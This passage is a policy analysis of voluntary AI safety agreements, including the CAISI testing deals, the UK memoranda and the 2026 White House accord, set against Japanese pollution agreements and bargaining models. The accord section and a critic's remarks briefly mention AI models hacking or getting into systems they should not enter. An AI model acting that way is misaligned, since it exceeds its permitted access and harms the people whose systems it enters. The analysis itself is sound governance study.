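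### Testing agreements with CAISI

The federal agreements cover access to models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

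NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow government staff to evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterward, and do research with the developer. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. A normal commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need these versions to find out whether the model could, for example, help with a cyberattack.

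Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

What a developer must do is much less clear. NIST described the agreements but did not include their text. Its description doesn't cover how long before a release CAISI gets a model, whether a developer must submit every model, how long an agreement lasts or what happens if a company stops cooperating. NIST also doesn't mention any power to delay a release. It presents the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements". Under the agreements as described, a developer could receive alarming results and release the model anyway. In Yokohama, by contrast, EPDC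 had to act on the city's instructions when its station was likely to cause pollution.

NIST adds that the drafters left the agreements flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but a company can more easily interpret a flexible duty in its own favour. A change of government can also lead to revised terms. A new administration renegotiated both 2024 agreements without any vote in Congress, whereas a new attorney general of California could not change the OpenAI memorandum unless OpenAI agreed.

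The executive order of June 2026, with its framework for government review, led to more agreements. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models. The White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same, and Meta hoped to sign soon. The framework was voluntary, but companies that stayed out could expect the White House to publicly urge them to join.

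### Britain's memoranda

The UK government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. It published the texts, none of which is legally binding. They are broad partnerships that cover safety among several subjects.

Anthropic's memorandum covers the possible use of its Claude models in public services, and work with the AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's memorandum covers the adoption of AI in government and industry and possible investment in data centres, and the company agreed to share more technical information with the Institute. Google DeepMind offered British scientists early access to some of its research tools and planned an automated laboratory in Britain. It also made a separate research arrangement with the Institute, which includes work on monitoring the reasoning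 that a model writes out before it answers.

These agreements are mostly plans to explore ideas or work together. They don't set a level of risk that a developer must stay below or a date by which it must hand over a model, so a breach would be hard to identify. If a company lost interest, the government would have no legal remedy, and the company would lose some goodwill with a potential customer. The government also wants these companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, which leaves ministers poorly placed to press hard on safety in the same document.

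The memoranda may still be a useful framework for the Institute's testing and research, which depend on developers being willing to give access. A published memorandum makes refusing a little more embarrassing for them.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump posted the text on his social media site the same day. It has two titles, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six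 AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Each company made four commitments:

1. To adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. To give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or getting into systems they should not enter.
3. To have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work.
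4. To set up an independent committee of its board to examine the reports of internal and external auditors.

The arrangement resembles company auditing, in which managers keep financial controls, an outside auditor checks them and a board committee reads the result. But auditors work from accounting standards that the client did not write, whereas under the accord each company designs its own controls. The four commitments do not set a capability threshold, a test that a model must pass before release or a condition under which a company must stop.

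The accord's effect on the companies' behaviour depends on what they were doing before it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form or had previously promised to. The White House had also collected voluntary pledges from leading developers in 2023, but there was no mechanism to monitor them.

The accord originally had no dates. Trump said on the day that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and the administration later set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December, after the task force met the companies, the White House published deadlines on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety,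 hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because a company is due to hire its auditor a month before it is due to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check.

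The accord has no announced duration. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump's phrase "morally binding" is therefore a fair description of the signatories' obligations. The signatories acknowledged in the text that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

### How supporters and critics received the accord

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. At the event unveiling the accord and an executive order, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the four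 commitments, however, each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor, and no company gets to inspect another.

Supporters outside the administration were more measured. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start and said that the companies might do more.

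Amodei, another signatory, sounded less settled. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. He said this on the day of signing, which is odd if the accord was meant to be that mechanism.

Critics mostly objected that the terms relied on the companies' good faith. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI models and said the consequences would grow as the models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Other experts complained that the wording was vague. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating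 ambition*, summed up the terms as telling developers to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raises a narrower problem in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She sees a "giant loophole" in the promise of independent assessment and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in rules about who qualifies. The gap still exists, because the published deadlines specify only when a company should hire an auditor, and the only qualification mentioned in reports of the accord is that the auditor be "independent".

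Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Speaker Mike Johnson said that an earlier House AI task force's proposals were already obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. The companies therefore signed when they had little reason to expect that refusing would lead to a federal law.

### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Who signed, and when | Main duties | Duration | Public text | After a breach |
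|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general, 27 October 2025 | Put the mission first on safety; keep a committee that can halt releases; meet and notify the state | Until both sides agree in writing to end it | Yes | San Francisco Superior Court; no set penalty |
| Delaware conditions | Attorney general's statement on OpenAI, announced 28 October 2025 | Nearly the same as California's | No end date announced | Official summary | No penalty announced |
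| CAISI testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024, later renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced May 2026 | Give access for tests before and after release; joint research | Not announced | Official description | Not announced |
| UK memoranda | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, February to December 2025 | Cooperate on public services, investment, science and safety research | Either side can walk away | Yes | No legal consequence |
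| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, empowered staff, external auditor, board committee | No end date announced | Yes | No enforcement mechanism announced |

OpenAI's terms with the two states depend on its nonprofit parent, its classes of shares and a committee that already existed, so an attorney general could not use the same memorandum with Google. They are also the only terms in the table backed by a named court.

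The British memoranda also differ from company to company, but mainly in what each company offers the country. Their safety provisions all amount to cooperation with the same institute.

CAISI's agreements are harder to classify. Each developer has its own, but NIST gave a single description of the three from May 2026, and CAISI had rewritten the two older ones to follow the same directives. That suggests a common template, perhaps with some details for each company. If so, the agreements resemble a public voluntary programme more than Yokohama's bargaining with EPDC.

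The accord is a single text with six signatories. Each company then writes its own roadmap and minimum standards, and no public authority has to approve either. This is as if each power company in Yokohama had set its own sulphur limit and hired the person who measured its emissions.

Coverage is uneven as well. OpenAI appears in all four groups, and Anthropic and Google in three. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Nvidia signed the accord but is not one of the five companies with announced testing agreements. No Chinese developer has signed any of these agreements.

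## Why a firm signs

A firm can refuse a negotiated agreement, so it signs only if it expects to do better by signing than by refusing. Economists use the term "background threat" for what the firm expects to happen if it refuses. For EPDC in 1964, the threat was losing the Isogo site. For European industries in the 1990s, it was usually a new law or tax.

### The bargaining model

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli model a regulator and a firm bargaining over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. An agreement can be cheaper for the firm than a law because it leaves the firm freer to choose its methods. Segerson and Miceli also set out this approach in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997).

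As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that cutting pollution by *a* units costs a firm *a*² under an agreement and 1.25*a*² under a law. The law under discussion would require a cut of 10 units, so complying would cost the firm 1.25 × 10² = 125.

If the law has a 20% chance of passing, refusing the agreement costs the firm 0.2 × 125 = 25 on average, so the firm will accept any agreement that costs it 25 or less, which means a cut of up to 5 units. If the government waits for the law, it can expect a cut of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Any agreement between 2 and 5 units therefore suits both sides. If the law has an 80% chance of passing, refusing costs the firm 100 on average, so it will accept a cut of up to 10 units, and the government can expect a cut of 8 units if it waits.

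| Chance that the law passes | Law's expected cut | Most the firm will accept | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 9 |

A deal is possible in every row. Segerson and Miceli prove more generally that, with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. In this example, the deal is possible partly because the agreement is more flexible and partly because costs rise faster than the size of the cut, so a firm would much rather make a small cut for certain than risk a large one. A certain cut of 2 units costs the firm 4, while a one-in-five chance of having to cut 10 costs it 25 on average. Even if the agreement were no cheaper per unit than the law, a firm facing the same 20% threat would accept a cut of about 4.5 units.

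Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides end up. With a 20% threat, a government that could make one final offer would ask for 5 units, and a firm in the same position would offer 2. If they are evenly matched, they might settle at 3.5. The side that loses more from each month without a deal will tend to give way. Information also matters, because officials rarely know a firm's costs. If the firm says it can't accept more than 3 units, a government with no way to check may believe it.

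A government with a weak threat gets poor terms even if it bargains well. With a 5% threat and all the bargaining power, it gets 2.5 units, hardly more than a government with a 20% threat and no bargaining power. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a more likely law generally leads to a larger cut. They add that if the law is likely enough, the agreement may, but will not necessarily, reach the level that is best for society.

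The lower end of the range in the table assumes that the government cares only about the size of the cut. If the government also counts the firm's costs, it may accept less. Suppose each unit of pollution cut is worth 25 to the public, the value at which a law requiring a cut of 10 units makes sense. If the law has an 80% chance of passing, the government would be as well off with an agreement to cut 5 units as with waiting for the law, although the law's expected cut is 8. At 20%, it would settle for about 1. Both sides can therefore be content with an agreement that cuts pollution less than the threatened law would have on average.

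The example also assumes the firm would cut nothing if left alone. A firm that was going to cut 3 units anyway, for its reputation or to please its customers, will sign an agreement to cut 3 without any threat.

In public voluntary programmes, the government gives firms publicity and some technical help for reaching a goal. Earlier research had treated these programmes as a cheap way to make a clumsy regulation unnecessary. In the model in Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. In that case, a voluntary programme may be a sign that the threat of a tax has already failed.

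### When several firms face one threat

The calculation changes when a government threatens a whole industry, because each firm can hope the others will do enough to avoid the law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting emissions by *x* units costs *x*² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, the regulator will tax both at $4 a unit, leaving each with $64.

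If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. But a firm that expects the other to take part does better by staying out and keeping its full $100. The participant will then cut all 4 units, because this earns it $84, compared with $64 under the tax. So in the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts. The industry reaches its target, but at a cost of $16 instead of the $8 it would have cost if the firms had shared the cuts.

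A stricter target makes the arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants emissions of 12, a firm acting alone has to cut 8 units and ends up with $36, the same as it would earn under the tax. It then gains nothing by acting alone, so the agreement may never form.

If the White House accord helped persuade Congress not to legislate, a developer that stayed out would benefit without making any commitments. Firm-specific agreements avoid this free-rider problem when the threat is also specific to the firm. For example, EPDC could not use another company's promises to get permission to build at Isogo.

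Arimura, Kaneko and colleagues, in *Political Economy of Voluntary Approaches*, find that the number of firms matters in Japan's national policy too. Ministries invite polluting firms or their associations onto advisory councils, where the environment ministry conveys its targets and how determined it is to introduce tougher measures. They know of no official government threat against the firms, but note that a threat can work without being mentioned. Negotiation works best with a few firms or with an association that controls its members. In Japanese steel, three companies produced more than 90% of the industry's emissions in 2013. But in electricity, more than 40 companies announced their entry when the government opened the household market in 2016, and Arimura and colleagues expect voluntary targets there to become harder to keep.

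Two Japanese cases described by Arimura and colleagues show how the strength of the threat affected the result. In 1996 the environment ministry committed to a national register of toxic chemical releases. Keidanren, the main business federation, objected to the ministry's pilot scheme but then ran its own inventory with 38 industry associations, which came to cover more than 80% of national emissions. A law followed in 1999. On climate change, industry associations chose their own targets, which Arimura and colleagues think were probably weaker than society's interest required. Few companies are likely to have been very afraid of emissions trading, since the ministry's attempt to introduce it in 2010 failed after energy-intensive industries objected.

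### How well the theory fits Japanese cities

Fear of a new law doesn't explain the terms that Yokohama obtained. In the example above, even a law certain to pass would lead the firm to accept only about 11 units, slightly more than the 10 the law would require. EPDC accepted a sulphur dioxide limit less than a quarter of the legal one. For fear of legislation to explain this, the company would have had to expect a much stricter national limit, at a time when the ministry would not even guarantee the city's conditions.

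A different threat can work better than the threat of a law. Suppose that refusing would lose the firm a building site worth 400 to it. The firm would then accept a cut of up to 20 units, even with no law in prospect. It responds to the expected loss from refusing, whatever the source, so a city that controls something valuable can obtain terms stricter than any law under discussion.

The best evidence for this comes from Kitakyushu. Welch and Hibiki (2003), in *An institutional framework for analysis of voluntary policy*, attribute both the city's choice of agreements and their effectiveness to four conditions:

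- national and local statutes were inadequate
- serious pollution had led citizens to press for action
- the city controlled resources other than regulation
- the city had some regulatory power of its own

Weak statutes and local regulatory power can coexist, because a city can have enough authority to make life difficult for a factory without having an emission standard strict enough to clean the air. Citizen pressure and city-controlled resources also made it harder for a factory to refuse. Kitakyushu had all four conditions at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them a city could do without. In *Japanese voluntary environmental agreements*, published a year earlier, Welch and Hibiki (2002) also named reciprocity, along with bargaining power, as a contributor to effectiveness.

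Citizens' pressure extended beyond Kitakyushu. Mori's *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism* cites two Japanese committees that attributed the country's pollution measures directly to a fierce nationwide protest movement. A company that refused a city's terms could expect demonstrations and petitions.

Schneider (2012), in *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements*, concludes that firms signed because of a more immediate threat than the abstract possibility of regulation, which is the usual threat behind voluntary agreements. This more immediate threat often involved "administrative guidance". He based his conclusion on a game-theoretical model of how local governments and companies dealt with each other before they signed, which he built from published research, interviews and surveys.

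Administrative guidance is informal pressure from officials on a company to do something the law does not require. The company usually agrees because it will need those officials' cooperation on something else. In Yokohama, every department reported to the pollution staff, so a company that wanted land, a permit or a water supply had to consider all its dealings with the city at once. Kitayama, writing about local government in Japan, holds that a lack of legal authority does not stop officials there and is at best an excuse.

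Schneider argues that this immediate pressure made the agreements involuntary. He classes them as an informal kind of command and control that is flexible and potentially very effective, but not very transparent or accountable. Trehearne (2007), in a master's thesis on Japan's agreements, also argues that any judgment of how voluntary they were has to consider coercion.

The companies' bargaining somewhat undercuts Schneider's command-and-control label. Under ordinary command and control, the regulator decides the final text, but EPDC and Tokyo Electric both got Yokohama to soften its terms. Existing factories that needed nothing from the city could also hold out, which a factory cannot do against a statute. Still, Schneider is right that if Japanese firms signed because a city could stop their projects, their record is weak evidence of what firms in other countries will promise when no one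 can stop them.

### Who has such power over AI developers

Some public authorities control things that AI developers need. The closest parallel to Yokohama's land clause is the power that two attorneys general used over OpenAI's restructuring. Few other developers give a state the same opportunity. The power is also largely a one-time one, since California had far less to offer or withhold once it had promised not to object.

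California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may create a new opening for a negotiated agreement. A company that wants to end a lawsuit has a reason to accept conditions, and losing in court is a much more immediate risk than a bill in committee.

Governments also buy AI, and a large buyer can write safety terms into a contract and take its business elsewhere if the company refuses. This helps only if the government values the safety terms more than the product. A ministry that is keen to use a model, as in the British memoranda, has little leverage to demand that its developer slow down. A buyer may even use its bargaining power to ask for fewer restrictions.

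#### Towns and data centres

Localities have power more directly like Yokohama's, because developers need land for data centres. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies' spending on such infrastructure has provoked grassroots opposition from both parties. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in almost all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count as given in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

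A town that doesn't want to refuse outright could ask for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a builder promises local groups benefits such as jobs, payments or noise limits in return for their support. This is a rough American counterpart to the Japanese agreements that residents signed. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents in the November votes cited local concerns about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

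In Yokohama, the people who could stop the power station were the ones who would breathe its smoke, so the city used its power to limit the smoke. A dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere, so the town that hosts the computers has no special reason to bargain over it. Few towns could judge a model's safety either. Yokohama assessed a chimney with four academics, some balloons and a wind tunnel, but a town council would need the developer's cooperation and a good deal of outside help to assess a frontier model.

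A developer can also try another town. If many towns refuse, that becomes harder, and the remaining towns gain bargaining power. A state government that controlled the permits or the power supply for many sites would have even more, and it could afford to hire experts.

#### Legislatures with bills

The threat of a federal law fits Segerson and Miceli's model best, but it was weak in late 2026. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September, with OpenAI the company most in favour. In the same week, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington. By 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

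The companies themselves were asking for binding limits. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot.

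This conflicts with the bargaining model, which assumes the firm wants to avoid the law. A developer may prefer a law because it also binds its rivals, while an agreement binds only the developer that signs. In the earlier example, suppose each unit the firm cuts alone also costs it 5 in business lost to competitors. At a 20% threat, the largest cut it will accept drops from 5 units to about 3. Competition can therefore weaken a firm-specific agreement even when the firm sincerely wants stricter rules for everybody. If Sacks is right about the companies' motives, the threat of a law has even less force, because a firm will not make concessions to avoid something it expects to profit from.

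Some developers may also have their own reasons to be careful. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. A company with such concerns might sign a fairly strict agreement without being threatened, though perhaps only one that required what it had already decided to do.

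### The request to pause cryptography research

The US executive branch has the most ways to pressure firms. It decides on export controls, which Anthropic was trying to get lifted in June 2026, and it tests unreleased models. Reports emerged in December 2026 of what looks like an American case of administrative guidance.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government in 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

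On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted only a small team to do any further work, in close coordination with the NSA. VandeHei also writes that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

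The companies answered two days later in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They had also tightened security around their most capable models and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

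The statement did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. The companies defended the research, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA also pushed back, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

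Judging by the public record, the companies did things that required little sacrifice and that they had their own reasons to do. Neither company gains if a method of breaking encryption leaks. Stopping the research would have been a much greater sacrifice, since other laboratories could carry on, and the companies did not publicly agree to it. They may have agreed to more in private. The statement and the press accounts do not show what, if anything, the NSA threatened, but a company that depends on the government for export permission can feel pressure without an explicit threat.

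VandeHei goes further and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what he calls something like "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of it as smart and proactive. The NSA's denial leaves the extent of this control in dispute. If his account is accurate, the arrangement shares the merit and faults that Schneider found in Japan. Officials can act within days when a statute would take years, but nobody outside can tell what they asked for or whether the companies did it. Yokohama's dealings with EPDC at least ended in an exchange of documents with fourteen numbered conditions.

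### Refusing and leaving

How much a developer loses by refusing depends on when the government asks, as it did for Yokohama's factories. An AI developer has more to lose during a restructuring, or when it is seeking a data-centre permit, an export licence or a government contract. At other times, an official often has only persuasion and publicity to rely on, as the White House did with Meta.

Frontier developers return to authorities more often than a power company does, because they release new models every few months and keep needing more electricity and land. An authority that controlled one of those recurring needs could ask for new terms each time. But outside the federal government, few authorities both control a need that recurs for every developer and have the expertise to know what to ask for.

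A firm can move some parts of its business more easily than others. It can build its next data centre in another state or country, even though it can't move a finished one. It can also move its headquarters, though California's memorandum makes that harder for OpenAI. Leaving the United States would be far more disruptive, and the firm would still have to follow the rules of the countries where it sells.

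Most of these powers never applied to foreign developers, so those developers don't have to leave to avoid them. No attorney general in California or Delaware can hold up the restructuring of a Chinese laboratory, and the NSA can't ask one to pause. American companies can use this in negotiations to argue against strict terms, and the argument has some substance. In the cryptography case, the companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

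## How the terms are set and revised

A firm that has decided to sign still wants the weakest terms it can get, and it usually knows better than officials how weak those terms are. It knows what its equipment can do, what a further cut would cost and what it plans to build next, while officials rely on what the firm tells them and what they can measure themselves.

Suppose the city doesn't know whether cutting *a* units costs the firm in the earlier example *a*² or, because its equipment is older, 4*a*². To get a building site worth 400 to it, the firm would accept a cut of up to 20 units in the first case but only 10 in the second. If the city wants the plant, the safe course is to ask for 10. A firm with the lower costs then spends 100 to get the site, and it has no reason to mention that it could have cut twice as much.

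The firm's costs matter less when the threat is a law, because high costs make both the agreement and the law more expensive for the firm. In the earlier example these two effects cancel exactly, so the government wouldn't need to know the costs. It would still need to know the baseline, or the firm could bargain hard and then agree to a cut it was going to make anyway.

*The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) compares two ways that US programmes have set targets. In the 33/50 programme, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked every participant to cut its emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. In WasteWise, each firm chose how much to reduce its waste. An agency needs to know much less about a firm if the firm sets its own target, but it then has trouble judging success, and firms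 are unlikely to choose targets that are hard to meet.

Safety frameworks are closer to WasteWise, as are the internal standards that each signatory of the White House accord is due to have by 31 January 2027. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes excerpts showing that the numbers developers have picked vary a good deal. Microsoft promises to repeat its initial risk tests on a frontier model at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50% on a particular coding benchmark. An outsider can't easily tell which of these commitments are demanding for the companies that chose them.

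Even a strict numerical threshold can be weak in practice, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities. Only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate those abilities.

Yokohama narrowed its information gap by collecting its own evidence before it discussed terms. Even so, the 500 ppm limit required little more of EPDC once the company had agreed on the fuel. The clause that named the coal was the main constraint, and an inspector could check a coal delivery. An agreement with an AI developer might likewise work better if it specified things a tester can observe, such as which version of a model the developer hands over and when, rather than an acceptable level of risk.

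### What an authority gains by tailoring

The firm's superior knowledge is also a reason to negotiate, since the firm reveals some of it in the talks. Ridgley describes Japanese negotiations as a kind of audit of all the pollution from one plant, covering smoke, waste water, noise and smell. The talks often led to a pollution prevention plan for the whole site, with changes to the production process as well as to the chimney. The company could also plan with some certainty, because the authority might change the rules later but would not do so without warning.

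In one American example, the EPA made an agreement with the paper company Weyerhaeuser. According to Lund, in *Project XL*, waste water from the bleach plant is the largest concern at a pulp and paper mill. Weyerhaeuser offered to cut this waste water in exchange for more freedom in how it achieved the air-emission reductions that the law would have required, and it expected to avoid $10 million in capital spending. A uniform industry rule could not easily have made that trade, because the trade depended on the equipment at one mill.

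AI developers also differ in ways that matter for safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot monitor or withdraw the copies that others download. An agreement might therefore concentrate on monitoring for the first company and on testing before release for the second.

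Tailoring terms to a company's finances is harder to justify for AI developers. A Japanese authority could give a struggling factory more time to comply, at the risk of some harm to the people living near it. A struggling AI developer might have a model as dangerous as any other developer's, and its users and victims could be anywhere.

### Project XL and the cost of negotiating

Officials in Ako and Himeji told Ridgley that negotiating a Japanese agreement took from about a month to a year, and that the longest talks were for very complex projects. Azhar's cases in Hokkaido fit this range, except for the agreements on waste sites that were reached in a couple of weeks. Supporters of the agreements say that even long negotiations take less time than passing new legislation.

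A similar program in the United States moved much more slowly. In March 1995 President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced Project XL, short for "eXcellence and Leadership". A company could propose to replace or modify particular environmental requirements at its site, provided that the result was better for the environment than the existing rules. The EPA wanted 50 such experiments and planned for each to take six months from proposal to agreement. By December 1999 it had approved 15. Another 16 were still in process, two of them for more than four years.

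Blackman and Mazurek's *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999) surveyed 11 of the early projects and found that setting up an agreement cost over $450,000 on average. The final report on the same research, Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues' *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, splits this into $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for the EPA's regional office. The full cost was higher because the survey left out time spent by EPA headquarters, local regulators and residents.

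Consultation with residents and environmental groups accounted for only about a fifth of the total cost, though critics had expected it to be the expensive part. About half came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Both the companies and EPA staff complained that nobody had made clear what counted as "superior environmental performance", and that EPA offices did not coordinate.

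The most ambitious proposals cost the most. Every project in the more expensive group either covered several facilities or included a request for a cap on a plant's total air emissions, in place of a new permit each time the production process changed. None of the cheaper projects included such a request, and only one covered more than one facility. Eleven projects are too few to separate the effect of complexity from other factors, and all of them came from the programme's first months. The EPA later simplified its procedure, and Lund, who managed the programme, reports that a project at Atlantic Steel took eight months from first discussions to a signed agreement on its first phase.

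Japanese cities had advantages that the EPA lacked. Ridgley points out that a single municipality could control building permits, land and water supply, whereas an American factory needed separate permits from federal, state and local agencies. Project XL also had no statute of its own. The EPA could change its regulations but not the laws behind them, and companies worried that private citizens would sue them for breaking the ordinary rules. The EPA therefore wrote each company's terms into a permit or a site-specific rule, which protected the company but added another stage to the process.

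#### The dispute at 3M

The hardest negotiation that Lund describes was with the manufacturer 3M, over its plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota. 3M wanted a single cap on emissions and the freedom to rearrange production under it. The two sides then had to agree on what the plant's emissions would have been without the deal.

The negotiators could measure past emissions, but 3M didn't know what it would be making at Hutchinson in future. Like many companies, 3M also routinely emitted less than its permit allowed, to avoid breaking the limit by accident. National environmental groups objected to measuring the cap against the permit, because 3M's emissions could then rise and still count as an improvement. 3M wanted credit for pollution controls it had installed voluntarily. Without that credit, it would face a tougher target than a company that had done nothing.

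The EPA and 3M devised a formula that dealt with all of this, but Lund concedes that it was too complicated to explain to the public. 3M resisted making it enforceable. With a permit deadline approaching and everyone worn out, the company withdrew.

The same difficulties would be worse with an AI developer. It does not know exactly what its next model will be able to do, let alone the one after that. Many developers may also be doing more than their published frameworks require. If so, an agreement that turned a developer's framework into a contract would allow it to become less careful than it is now, just as a cap at the permitted level would have allowed 3M to pollute more.

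Baselines also affect how far to trust Project XL's results. Lund credits three projects with eliminating about 20,900 tons of common air pollutants in 1997 and 1998. The EPA calculated this by subtracting each plant's actual emissions from its baseline, so the total is only as reliable as those baselines, and negotiators in the 3M talks struggled over theirs.

#### Why high costs lead to weak terms

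Krupnick and colleagues also explain how negotiating costs affect the terms. A firm joins only if it comes out ahead after paying to negotiate. When negotiating costs more, the regulator has to offer larger savings, which leaves less room for strict standards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that relaxing some rules would save a firm $1 million, and that each extra ton of pollution it cuts in return costs it $10,000. If negotiating were free, the firm would accept a cut of up to 100 tons. If the negotiation cost it $350,000 in lawyers and meetings, it would accept no more than 65.

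This hurts small firms most, because negotiating costs them as much as it costs large firms. Nearly all the companies in the survey were fairly large.

### The sums for a handful of developers

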